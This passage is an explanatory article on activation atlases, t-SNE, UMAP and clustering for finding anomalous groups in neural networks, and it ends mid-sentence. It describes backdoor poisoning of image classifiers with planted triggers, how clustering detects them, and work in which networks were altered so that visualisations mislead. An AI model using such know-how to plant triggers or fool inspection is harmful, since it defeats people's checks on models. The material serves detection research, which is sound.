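# Activation atlases and topological maps as tools for finding anomalous clusters in neural networks

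## What is a map of a network's activations, and what counts as an anomaly on it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "fireboat", in a series of stages. Each stage produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A map of the network's activations is a picture of thousands or millions of these lists, in which inputs with similar lists appear close together or in linked groups. Activation atlases, t-SNE and UMAP plots, and topological graphs are all such maps.

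Researchers use such maps to get an overview of what a network has learned and to find unexpected groups of inputs, such as photographs that a classifier recognises by a watermark or training examples that somebody has tampered with. Accuracy figures do not expose these groups, because a classifier that relies on a watermark scores well if the test photographs carry the same watermark.

### Activation vectors

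A network consists of layers that work in sequence. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron combines numbers from the layer before into one new number, its activation. A layer of 512 neurons therefore gives 512 numbers for one input, and that list is the input's activation vector at that layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, these 512 numbers fix a point in the layer's activation space, which has 512 dimensions, one per neuron.

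Much of the early work on maps used InceptionV1, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and won the 2014 ImageNet competition. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) lists 256, 480 and 512 neurons in three of the network's earlier layers. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of a photograph and produces an activation vector for each patch. In one middle layer, the patches form a 14 by 14 grid, so one photograph yields 196 vectors. *TopoAct* and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the activation atlas, both use one randomly chosen patch per photograph. Each point on their maps therefore stands for a patch, which may show a dog's ear or only the grass behind the dog. In language models, each token (a word or piece of a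 word) has its own vector at each layer.

What a map shows depends heavily on the layer. In InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues found mostly textures and simple patterns in the early layers, features such as eyes, leaves and water in the middle layers, and features close to the final classes in the last layers. Similar fabrics can lie close together in an earlier layer and far apart in a later one, where the network distinguishes types of clothing.

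### Distance, PCA and k-means

The similarity of two activation vectors can be measured by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1 because the second is twice the first. A vector's nearest neighbours are the vectors most similar to it by the chosen measure, so changing the measure can change the neighbours.

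In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of dimensions before looking for groups, because Euclidean distance separates near points from far ones less well in very high-dimensional spaces.

The oldest common way to reduce the number of dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in activation space along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. An investigator can plot every point on a page using only the first two directions. In this flat picture, called a projection, two groups that differ only along a discarded direction overlap. The newer methods t-SNE and UMAP also produce flat projections, but they focus on keeping near neighbours close together and preserve large distances much less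 faithfully.

Clustering algorithms sort the points into groups, whether or not anyone has plotted them. In k-means, the investigator first chooses a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k groups from any data, even a single featureless cloud. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, criticised a whole class of clustering methods for this, and the criticism applies directly to networks. Chen and colleagues, who set k to 2 to separate tampered training examples from clean ones, note that k-means splits the data in two even when nobody has tampered with it.

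DBSCAN, another widely used algorithm, groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points ungrouped, as outliers. It needs no k, but the investigator still has to set a radius and a minimum number of points within it, and those settings determine which points count as isolated.

### Two families of map, and three things to put on them

Maps of activations are either two-dimensional layouts or graphs of clusters. Methods such as PCA, t-SNE and UMAP make a layout by giving every activation vector a position on the page. An activation atlas starts from such a layout, lays a grid over it and fills each cell with a synthetic image of the average activation there. To make a graph, software finds clusters in activation space, draws each one as a node and joins two nodes when their clusters share points. TopoAct builds its graphs with a method called Mapper.

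Rathore and colleagues argue for the graph because averaging points in a flat layout can mix vectors that were never neighbours, whereas Mapper clusters the vectors before any flattening. This is a real advantage, but Mapper has more settings to choose. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the vectors directly, with methods including k-means and DBSCAN, but kept the flat layout because they found the images from clustering less interpretable. They acknowledge that this judgement was subjective and call the trade-off an open question.

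Investigators usually map activations, but some map attributions, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) divide a classifier's output score among the pixels of a photograph, so that the shares add up to the score, and then cluster the resulting heatmaps. Two photographs lie close together on their map when the classifier relied on similar regions of the image, whatever else the photographs contain. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) compares raw pixels, activations and heatmaps for detecting tampered images. Raw pixels carry no information about the network, while activations carry some about what it has learned. The paper argues that heatmaps carry information more closely related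 to how the network decides.

The third option is to map learned features. Each point is then a direction in activation space, such as one found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns many directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. A tight group on such a map is a family of related features and contains no inputs. The anomalies a map can show depend on what each dot represents. In the overview plot of *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), for example, each dot is a whole class of images, so a single strange photograph cannot appear on it.

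### Origins

According to *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015), plots of networks' internal representations were already fairly common by the mid-2010s. For *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014), Andrej Karpathy took 50,000 ImageNet photographs, extracted 4,096 numbers for each from a late layer of a network, and used t-SNE to place photographs with similar numbers near each other. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used t-SNE to lay out the training images that most strongly activate a single neuron, in order to separate the different things it responds to. The 2019 activation atlas returned to a global view, replacing the photographs with synthetic images of averaged activations from a million inputs. In the same year, TopoAct applied Mapper, a method Singh and colleagues published in 2007, to 300,000 activation vectors from InceptionV1.

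### Clusters, outliers and anomalous clusters

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. An outlier is a point that lies far from all or nearly all others. Both definitions require specifying the space in which the points lie. If photographs form a cluster on a UMAP plot, that describes their positions on a page. It does not necessarily mean that they form a cluster in the activation space of the last layer, which would be a fact about the network.

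An anomalous cluster is a group of inputs that the model represents similarly for a reason the investigator did not expect. Because this definition depends on the investigator's judgement as well as on distance, an anomalous cluster need not be small or far from other clusters. For example, Hohman and colleagues report that InceptionV1 accurately classifies photographs of tench, a yellow-brown fish, but relies partly on a feature that responds to hands holding a fish. Presumably many of the training photographs show anglers with their catch. Photographs that share this feature could form an ordinary-looking group on a map.

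For the purely geometric part of the question, whether a group is compact and separate, the standard measure is the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw introduced. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A point whose average distance is 1 to the other points in its cluster and 4 to those in the nearest other cluster has a silhouette score of (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. If the two distances are equal, the score is 0 and the point lies between the clusters. If they are swapped, the score is −0.75 and the point probably belongs in the other cluster. The average score over all points measures the quality of the whole clustering, and the Python library scikit-learn computes it with *silhouette_score*.

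A high average silhouette score can be misleading. Rousseeuw describes eight points, seven in the same place and one far away. Splitting them into two clusters gives an average score of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1, although the second "cluster" is a single outlier. He also warns that the measure suits compact, roughly spherical clusters. The score also depends on the space in which it is computed, so a score computed from positions on a t-SNE plot measures how well the clusters separate on the plot, not in the original activations.

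### Four causes of an unexpected group

Suppose a map of everything labelled "speed limit" shows one large group of points and a smaller one off to the side. At least four things could have produced the smaller group.

The network may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The neural network they trained on the same collection also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders.

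Or the labels may be wrong. If an annotator labeled a batch of yield signs as speed limit signs, the activation vectors for that batch could still resemble those of other yield signs and sit apart from those of real speed limit signs.

An anomalous cluster may come from a backdoor, an association between a trigger and a label that somebody planted in the training data. Chen and colleagues built such a case by adding the image of a post-it note to stop signs, labelling them as speed limits and training a network on a mixture of doctored and ordinary signs. The network then classified any stop sign with a note as a speed limit. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network was using different features to label the doctored signs and the real speed limits, and the two groups did form separate clusters in the last hidden layer.

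The fourth possibility is that the group consists of rare but legitimate inputs, such as speed limit signs photographed at night. Many classes contain such natural subgroups, so a method that treats every subgroup as an attack will discard good data.

Position alone does not distinguish these cases, since each can produce a main mass and a smaller group. The first and third can even involve the same cue. A watermark is a shortcut if it got into the training data by accident and a backdoor if an attacker put it there, so the only difference may be the history of the data. An investigator has to examine the inputs to tell the causes apart. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in one suspicious cluster of handwritten digits labelled 0 and got a picture of a 9. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

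### False alarms and omissions

A map can mislead by showing a group that does not exist in activation space or that has an innocent explanation, or by failing to show a real group. Some distortion is unavoidable in any flat layout. Karpathy noted that nobody can fit 4,096 dimensions exactly into two. In one version of his plot, he drew lines between neighbouring pictures, bright red where the true distance was large, so that viewers could see which neighbours were not really close.

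Omissions are harder to notice because they leave nothing on the map to question. Rathore and colleagues found a clear case in a middle layer of InceptionV1, where their graph branched into patches with animal legs and patches with human faces. When they applied PCA to all 300,000 of the layer's activation vectors, the split was not visible. When they repeated PCA on only the roughly 86,000 vectors around the branch point, the leg and face patches separated from the points around them. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas can also lose a group if its grid cells are too large, because an important feature is then averaged with everything else in its cell.

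Using a numerical score instead of judging clusters by eye does not remove either error. Chen and colleagues proposed the silhouette score as a test for tampering and suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when no trusted clean data are available. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the score on sets of clean images and on sets that also contained images with triggers. Many clean sets scored high enough to look tampered with, and in the lower range the two kinds of set overlapped too much for the score to separate them.

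## How is an activation atlas made?

An activation atlas turns a million activations into a grid of small synthetic images, each representing a group of nearby activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the procedure for InceptionV1, and later atlases follow it with small changes. The details matter for finding anomalies because a small group of unusual inputs can be lost when the software selects which activations to keep, or when it averages them.

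### From photographs to grid cells

Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network, up to the layer they wanted to map. From each photograph they kept the activation vector of one random patch, avoiding the edges of the image because of boundary effects. At a layer with 512 neurons, this gives a table with a million rows and 512 columns. They found that 100,000 rows were often enough.

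They used training photographs to see what the network had learned to recognise. A different collection would give a different atlas, so they suggest running an unfamiliar dataset through a trained network and reading the atlas as a summary of what the dataset contains.

UMAP then places the vectors on a two-dimensional map, and the software averages the vectors in each grid cell neuron by neuron, using their original 512 numbers rather than their two map coordinates. UMAP only determines which vectors are averaged together, but this matters because vectors that it mistakenly places in the same cell will be blended.

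Finally, each cell gets an icon, a synthetic image of its average vector. Carter and colleagues can also scale the icons by the number of vectors in each cell, so that larger icons mark denser regions of the layout.

### Drawing the icon

People can't readily interpret a list of 512 averages, so feature visualisation works backwards from the list to an image. The software starts with random noise, feeds it to the network and compares the resulting activation vector, h, with the target vector, v. It then calculates how a small change to each part of the image would affect the match, adjusts the whole image to improve it while leaving the network unchanged, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

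The usual measure of the match is the dot product, h · v, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Its weakness is that a long vector can score well while pointing in the wrong direction. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and n sets how heavily the angle counts. Suppose the target is (1, 0), one image produces the vector (3, 4) and another (2, 0). The plain dot products are 3 and 2, so the first image scores higher, even though it excites the second neuron more than the target neuron. The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1. With n = 4, the scores become 3 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.39, and 2 × 1⁴ = 2, so the second image scores higher. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) also applies the recipe with a fourth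 power, and sets a minimum of 0.1 for the angle term.

This formula still gives a higher score to longer activation vectors. An image that produces (20, 0) scores higher than one that produces (2, 0), so an icon can show an exaggerated version of the average activation it represents.

Carter and colleagues also whiten the activation space. Some neurons vary much more than others, and many rise and fall together, so the activation vectors spread further in some directions than in others. Whitening rescales the space so that the spread is equal in every direction, which keeps a few highly variable directions from dominating the match. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the icons, but wrote that they did not fully understand why.

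Without constraints, the optimisation tends to produce fine, static-like patterns that strongly excite the neurons but are meaningless to a person. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a paper on a variant of the technique, describes two common remedies. One is to change the image randomly in every cycle, for example by cropping it or adding noise, so that only robust patterns survive. The other is to build the image from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels, which makes the fine static easier to suppress. Both make icons more legible, but they also make an icon depend partly on somebody's choice of what a natural image should look like.

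### Which class a cell supports

An icon may show what the activations in a cell have in common, but not what the network does with them. For that, Carter and colleagues compute an attribution for every activation vector and every class. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The attribution of activation vector h to class c is

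h · ∇ₕ logit_c

where ∇ₕ logit_c, the gradient, lists how fast the logit rises as each neuron's activation rises. If h is (2, 3) and the gradient for "fireboat" is (0.5, −0.1), the attribution is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so this patch counts modestly towards "fireboat". The software averages the attributions in a cell and labels the cell with the class that comes out highest.

In mixed5b, InceptionV1's last layer before the logits, the relationship between activations and logits is linear, so the calculation is straightforward. In earlier layers the formula is an approximation that treats everything between the layer and the output as linear. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues tested that approximation on several image classifiers in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024). For 20 random classes and all of ImageNet's validation photographs, they summed activation times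 gradient over a whole layer and compared the total with the actual logit. The correlation was nearly perfect for most layers, but it was much worse when they measured from the pixels or when the network used batch normalisation, a common component.

This supports the formula for the middle and late layers, but only for totals over a layer. A cell's label is instead based on an average over single patches from many photographs, which ignores what surrounded each patch. In the early layers the attributions are also tiny, because a texture alone is weak evidence for any class, and Carter and colleagues warn that the top labels there are fairly arbitrary.

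### Reading an atlas

In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through InceptionV1, animal heads fill the top left. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various surfaces, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and water. The opposite side has text, with people above it. Between the two sides is round fruit, sorted mostly by colour.

The labels add information the icons lack. Many of the water cells support "starfish", "sea lion" or "hippopotamus", though no animal appears in them. Cells with people support objects and clothes, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", because ImageNet has very few classes for people. Carter and colleagues expected the network to use water as evidence for sea animals, but an investigator with a different task might call the same pattern a shortcut.

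Readers can also follow paths across the flat layout. One path in the fruit region seems to track the size and number of fruits, and another in the region of people runs from a single person to a crowd. Along a path through the plants, the icons get gradually blurrier. The network could conceivably use this blur to judge the size of objects, since close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurred foliage behind them. Carter and colleagues drew these paths after the layout was made, and they caution that a line that is smooth on the layout may not be smooth in activation space.

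Comparing atlases of different layers shows how concepts form. In an example from Google's announcement of the atlas, the cells that support the class "cabbage" are nonspecific in mixed3b, show leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and show leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. Later layers also combine concepts. Sand and water occupy separate cells in mixed4c, both with strong attributions to "sandbar", but a single cell in mixed5b contains both. An anomaly that consists of two ordinary things occurring together might therefore have no cell of its own until late in the network.

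### Atlases of a single class

To study one class, Carter and colleagues first fade each icon in the full atlas according to how little it contributes to that class. For "fireboat", three groups remain visible in layer mixed4d: windows, cranes and water. The windows group supports "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network apparently needs the water group to distinguish the two.

A class activation atlas discards all the activations that do not matter to the class before computing a new layout. Carter and colleagues generally got better results here with t-SNE than with UMAP, and they suspect this is because the data are much sparser. The atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears, white snouts, red fur and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably because artichoke plants blossom.

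A class atlas depends on how the software selects activations. It can keep only those whose strongest attribution is to that class, or it can keep any with a large attribution to the class, even if another class receives more. The first rule would drop fish from the "snorkel" atlas if fish mostly supported some other class. The second is better for finding suspicious cues, since these often support another class more strongly. For instance, the baseball stitching that Carter and colleagues found in the evidence for "great white shark" supports "baseball" most strongly.

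### What averaging and sampling lose

Suppose a grid cell contains 100 activation vectors from a layer with two neurons. Ninety-eight of them are (1, 0), which might represent grass, and two are (0, 1), a watermark. The average is (0.98, 0.02). Its cosine similarity to the grass vector is 0.9998, so the optimisation will produce an icon of grass with no sign of the watermark. Scaling the icon by density does not help, because its size depends only on the total of 100 vectors.

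Averaging affects the labels in the same way. If each watermark vector has an attribution of 5 to "horse" and the grass vectors have none, the cell's average attribution to "horse" is 0.1. Any class that the grass supports slightly more strongly will become the cell's label instead.

An even split causes a different error. With 50 vectors of each kind, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which lies at 45 degrees to both. The icon then shows a hybrid of grass and watermark that may not match any patch in any photograph, so a strange icon can be an artefact of averaging within a grid cell.

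Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their icons have a uniform skin colour, which they suspect reflects the training photographs. Averaging may also have contributed, because if most of the people in a cell have similar skin, the average will look more uniform than the photographs do.

A finer grid reduces the problem, because the two watermark vectors might then fall in a separate cell if UMAP had placed them slightly apart from the grass vectors. In some of their interactive atlases, Carter and colleagues link the grid to the zoom level, so that cells split as the reader zooms in. But a finer grid produces many more icons, each based on fewer vectors.

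Sampling can miss rare inputs even before the averaging. If a layer's patches form a 14 by 14 grid and the software ignores the outermost ring, it picks one of the remaining 12 × 12 = 144 positions for each photograph. If an artefact appears in 1,000 of the million photographs and occupies one of these positions each time, the expected number of sampled vectors that contain it is 1,000 / 144, or about 7. Seven points in a million are easy to overlook, and they will probably share a cell with many others.

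With a sample of 100,000 photographs, the expected number falls to 0.7, and there is an even chance that the atlas contains no trace of the artefact. A larger artefact would contribute more vectors, about 63 in the larger sample if it covered a block of three by three positions. Location matters more than size, because this sampling rule avoids corners and borders. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on horse pictures was in a corner, and the padding that served as a cue for aeroplanes ran along the borders. In later layers each vector draws on a larger area of the photograph, so some evidence from the margins may still reach the positions that can be sampled.

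The standard atlas is designed to show what is typical, so an investigator looking for anomalies could instead keep several patches per photograph, including those at the edges, or sample heavily from one suspect class.

### Other limits that its makers report

Besides grid size, the layout method also affects the atlas. Carter and colleagues say that the output can be very sensitive to the method's settings, and that UMAP and t-SNE, both reasonable choices, can give different results. A full run takes several minutes to several hours, so it is practical to make more than one atlas with different settings and check whether a suspicious region still appears.

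Similar features land in random places in the atlases of different layers or different models. Carter and colleagues concede that it is hard to learn anything from looking at the atlases of two slightly different models. This rules out detecting tampering by laying a suspect model's atlas over a clean model's and looking for the cell that differs.

An atlas also shows only the combinations of activations that occurred in the sample, which are a tiny fraction of those a few hundred neurons can produce. It doesn't show what the network would do with a new combination, such as one produced by a familiar object carrying a trigger that appears in none of the photographs.

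Averaging the activations in a cluster, rather than in a grid cell, guarantees a result near real activations. Carter and colleagues also tried spherical k-means, which groups vectors by direction, but did not find its icons any better. Their other reason for keeping the grid was that cells can split and merge as a reader zooms while everything stays in place. Neither reason concerns finding small groups, for which clustering may still be the better choice.

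### Can the icons mislead?

Feature visualisation has drawn serious criticism. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the visualisations showed any picture they chose, while accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. That requires deliberate tampering with the model, but their second result concerns an ordinary InceptionV1, the network used for the original atlases.

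They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. So they made a visualisation for each output class and compared its activations with those of photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

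Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much anyone can learn from such images. A visualisation approximates the input that excites a unit most. Suppose a user knows that input, the input that excites the unit least, and both activation values. The user can always predict the response to a new image by guessing the midpoint of the two values, which will be wrong by at most half the difference between them. For neural networks in general, no other use of the same information can guarantee a smaller error, because knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its shape elsewhere.

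Both results apply to atlases only indirectly, because the experiment used visualisations of single output units and the theorem is about a unit's extremes. An atlas icon has to match a whole vector of several hundred numbers, which constrains the image far more, and an investigator can check the match by feeding the icon back into the network. This check leaves open what happens in the layers before the target layer, where the network could process the icon unlike a natural image and still produce the right vector. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with real examples. In an atlas, that means looking at the photographs behind a cell before drawing any conclusion from its icon.

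*Feature Accentuation* offers a partial reply. It repeated the comparison with a similar measure and confirmed that conventional visualisations do badly. It then started the optimisation from a real photograph instead of noise, and added a penalty to keep the image's activations in a chosen layer close to the photograph's. The network processed the resulting images along paths like those for natural images. On average, the resulting images resembled the photographs of a class more closely than those photographs resembled one another.

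The penalty rewards this kind of similarity, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The paper also shows that the method can mislead. When used to strengthen "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it added bus-like details to the animal, where the network had detected none. In a test where people picked which of two images would activate a feature, they were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with ordinary example photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The advantage over ordinary photographs is slight, given standard errors of about 5 points.

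On newer networks, the images can be hard to read. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that the standard method fills them with repetitive patterns. When this method was used to make an image for each class of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the network assigned only 21% of the images to the intended class. On a t-SNE plot of five dog breeds, the standard images all fell on one point, away from the real dogs. VITAL's own method adjusts an image until its activations have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. ResNet50 recognised 99.9% of the resulting images, and a separate model, CLIP, recognised 67%, close to its 69% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a user study also found these images much easier to interpret.

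If an atlas's reference photographs come from the majority in a cell, the icon will look more convincing but will still omit the minority.

### Later atlases

Gilboa and Gur-Ari used atlases to compare networks that differed only in width, meaning the number of neurons per layer. They trained two networks to read handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and the other with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. The wide network's layout had subgroups that the narrow one's lacked, including 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. With small colour photographs, a wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. The classifier did not need these differences in style, so an investigator should expect more harmless subgroups in a wide layer than in a narrow one.

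The feature attribution atlas of Hamblin and colleagues maps the reasons a single feature responds. They computed attributions to the feature for 100,000 photographs, kept the 10,000 with the largest values and applied UMAP, the grid and the averaging to the attribution vectors instead of the activations. Photographs that excite the feature for different reasons can therefore appear in different places. They also passed every finished icon back through the network and coloured its border by the feature's response, so readers can at least partly check the icon.

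Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether people can read an atlas, in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*. They made atlases of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. A vision transformer summarises the whole image in one vector, the class token. They mapped this vector, so they didn't need to pick a random position in each image. They laid out the vectors with t-SNE and drew each icon by minimising the squared Euclidean distance between its activations and the cell's average, which matches the vector's length as well as its direction.

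Four pathologists then said what they saw in each icon. Gustav and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the pathologists agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.58 for the icons and 0.75 for real images. For cancers, it ranged from 0.82 with a few broad groups to 0.11 with eleven specific types. Gustav and colleagues attribute the low values to real similarities between cancers, since pathologists also disagree more about real images of those types. That is plausible for the cancers, but the lower agreement on colorectal tissue suggests that the icons also lose some of the information in the images.

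The tissue atlas has a 10 by 10 grid for roughly 80,000 training images, or about 800 per cell, so ten anomalous images in a cell would not visibly change its icon. But Gustav and colleagues also record how many images of each class fall into every cell, so a handful of tumour images in a cell full of muscle would show up in the counts even if the icon didn't change.

Other recent maps of vision models plot individual neurons or learned features instead of averaged activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each neuron by the 50 images that excite it most, converts those images into vectors with a version of CLIP and lays the neurons out with UMAP. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) similarly maps 32,000 features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, in an interactive tool called DinoVision. Each feature has its own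 dot, so averaging cannot hide a rare one. Using DinoVision, the researchers noticed some features that respond only on register tokens, which are extra vectors that correspond to no part of the image. These features seem to capture global properties such as lighting and motion blur.

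## How do t-SNE and UMAP decide where a point goes?

In an activation atlas, a layout algorithm, usually t-SNE or UMAP, determines which activation vectors share a grid cell. Most dot plots of activations also use one of the two. Both algorithms find each point's near neighbours in activation space and calculate how strongly to link them. They then move the points on the page, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart, until the arrangement settles.

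### From distances to affinities in t-SNE

The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton developed it from SNE, a method that Hinton and Roweis had published in 2002. The first step turns distances into affinities. The affinity of point i for point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

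where d is the Euclidean distance in activation space and the sum runs over all points other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on i, and σᵢ sets its width. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities of i add up to 1.

Suppose a dataset has four points, with B, C and D at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 from A, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007, which sum to 0.510. Dividing each by this sum gives affinities of about 0.72 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.01 for D. D is only 2.2 times as far from A as B is, but its affinity is less than a fiftieth of B's.

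These numbers depend on the width of the bell curve. With 2σ² = 4, the affinities would be 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The user doesn't set the width directly but chooses a perplexity, which van der Maaten and Hinton describe as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. It equals 2 to the power H, where

H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

is the entropy of the point's affinities. If A had equal affinities for all three points, its perplexity would be 3. The narrow curve in the example gives a perplexity of about 1.9, and the wide one gives 2.8. For every point separately, the software searches for the σ that produces the chosen perplexity. Points in crowded regions get a narrow curve and points in sparse regions a wide one, so all of them have roughly the same effective number of neighbours.

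The affinities are not yet mutual. B may have much closer neighbours than A and give A an affinity of only 0.10. t-SNE therefore adds the two values and divides by 2n, where n is the number of points:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

With four points, the shared affinity of A and B is (0.72 + 0.10) / 8, or about 0.10. The shared affinities of all ordered pairs add up to 1.

Van der Maaten and Hinton considered a simpler formula with one width for the whole dataset. An outlier would then have almost no affinity with any other point, so its position on the page would hardly affect the result. With the formula they adopted, each point's shared affinities add up to more than 1/(2n). Even a very remote point therefore gets a definite place near some other points, which can hide how remote it is.

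### Placing the points on the page

t-SNE also calculates affinities between the points' positions on the page, but it uses a different curve. Two points at a distance d on the page get a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + d²)

and their affinity q is this weight divided by the sum of the weights of all pairs. The curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the "t" in t-SNE. It has heavy tails, meaning that it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances.

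The heavy tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, while doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have far more moderately distant neighbours than a page can fit at the right distance. SNE used a Gaussian on the page as well as in the original space, and it placed these neighbours too far out. Each then exerted a slight pull, and together the pulls crushed the map towards its centre, leaving no gaps between natural clusters.

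The t-distribution's heavier tails turn moderate distances into long ones, which frees up room on the page. In the example, consider only A's own affinities and suppose B lies 0.5 from A on the page. To reproduce the ratios 0.72 : 0.27 : 0.01, C would have to be 1.1 from A and D 2.1 with a Gaussian, but 1.5 and 8.2 with the t-distribution. The t-distribution therefore puts D 16 times as far from A as B is, compared with 2.2 times in activation space.

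t-SNE looks for the arrangement that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the affinities q on the page differ from the affinities p in activation space:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The measure penalises separating neighbours more heavily than placing unrelated points close together. If two neighbours have an affinity of 0.10 in activation space but only 0.01 on the page, their term in the sum is 0.10 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If two unrelated points have an affinity of 0.01 in activation space but 0.10 on the page, their term is about −0.02. This second mistake still increases other terms in the sum, because the affinities on the page must add up to 1 and the extra 0.09 has to come from other pairs, but that penalty is spread thinly across them.

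### Attraction and repulsion

No formula gives the best arrangement directly, so t-SNE improves a poor one in small steps, a procedure known as gradient descent. At each step, the force between two points is proportional to

(p − q) × w × d

Points attract each other if their affinity on the page is too low and repel each other if it is too high.

Suppose B, C and D start at a distance of 1 from A on the page. If we again consider only A's affinities, each has an affinity of 0.33 on the page. For B, p − q is 0.72 − 0.33 = 0.39, so A and B attract each other strongly. For C it is −0.07, a slight repulsion, and for D it is −0.32, a strong one. A moves towards B and away from D. In a real dataset, B, C and D also have neighbours of their own, and the final layout balances the forces between all the points.

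The standard procedure starts with a tiny random cloud of points. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran it for 1,000 steps and multiplied every p by 4 during the first 50, which they called early exaggeration. The extra attraction pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another into a better overall arrangement. Modern software typically multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020, *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*). It also saves time by calculating affinities only for each point's nearest neighbours, whose number is usually set to three times the perplexity.

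Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on images of handwritten digits, using the pixels rather than a network's activations. It separated the ten digits almost perfectly without access to the labels. In one version they plotted 6,000 digits but used all 60,000 in the collection to calculate the affinities. They linked each digit to its 20 nearest neighbours and simulated random walks along the links. The affinity of one plotted digit for another was the share of walks from the first that reached the second before any other plotted digit. On this map, sevens written in the continental style formed their own small cluster. Classifying each digit by its nearest neighbour gave an error rate of 5.13% on the map and 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values, so the map kept close neighbours together very well.

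### How UMAP builds its graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) from topology and category theory, but they also describe it computationally, as building a weighted graph of neighbours and then drawing that graph on a page.

For each point, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It doesn't require Euclidean distance, so an investigator can base the distances on cosine similarity instead. The weight of the link from point i to its neighbour j is

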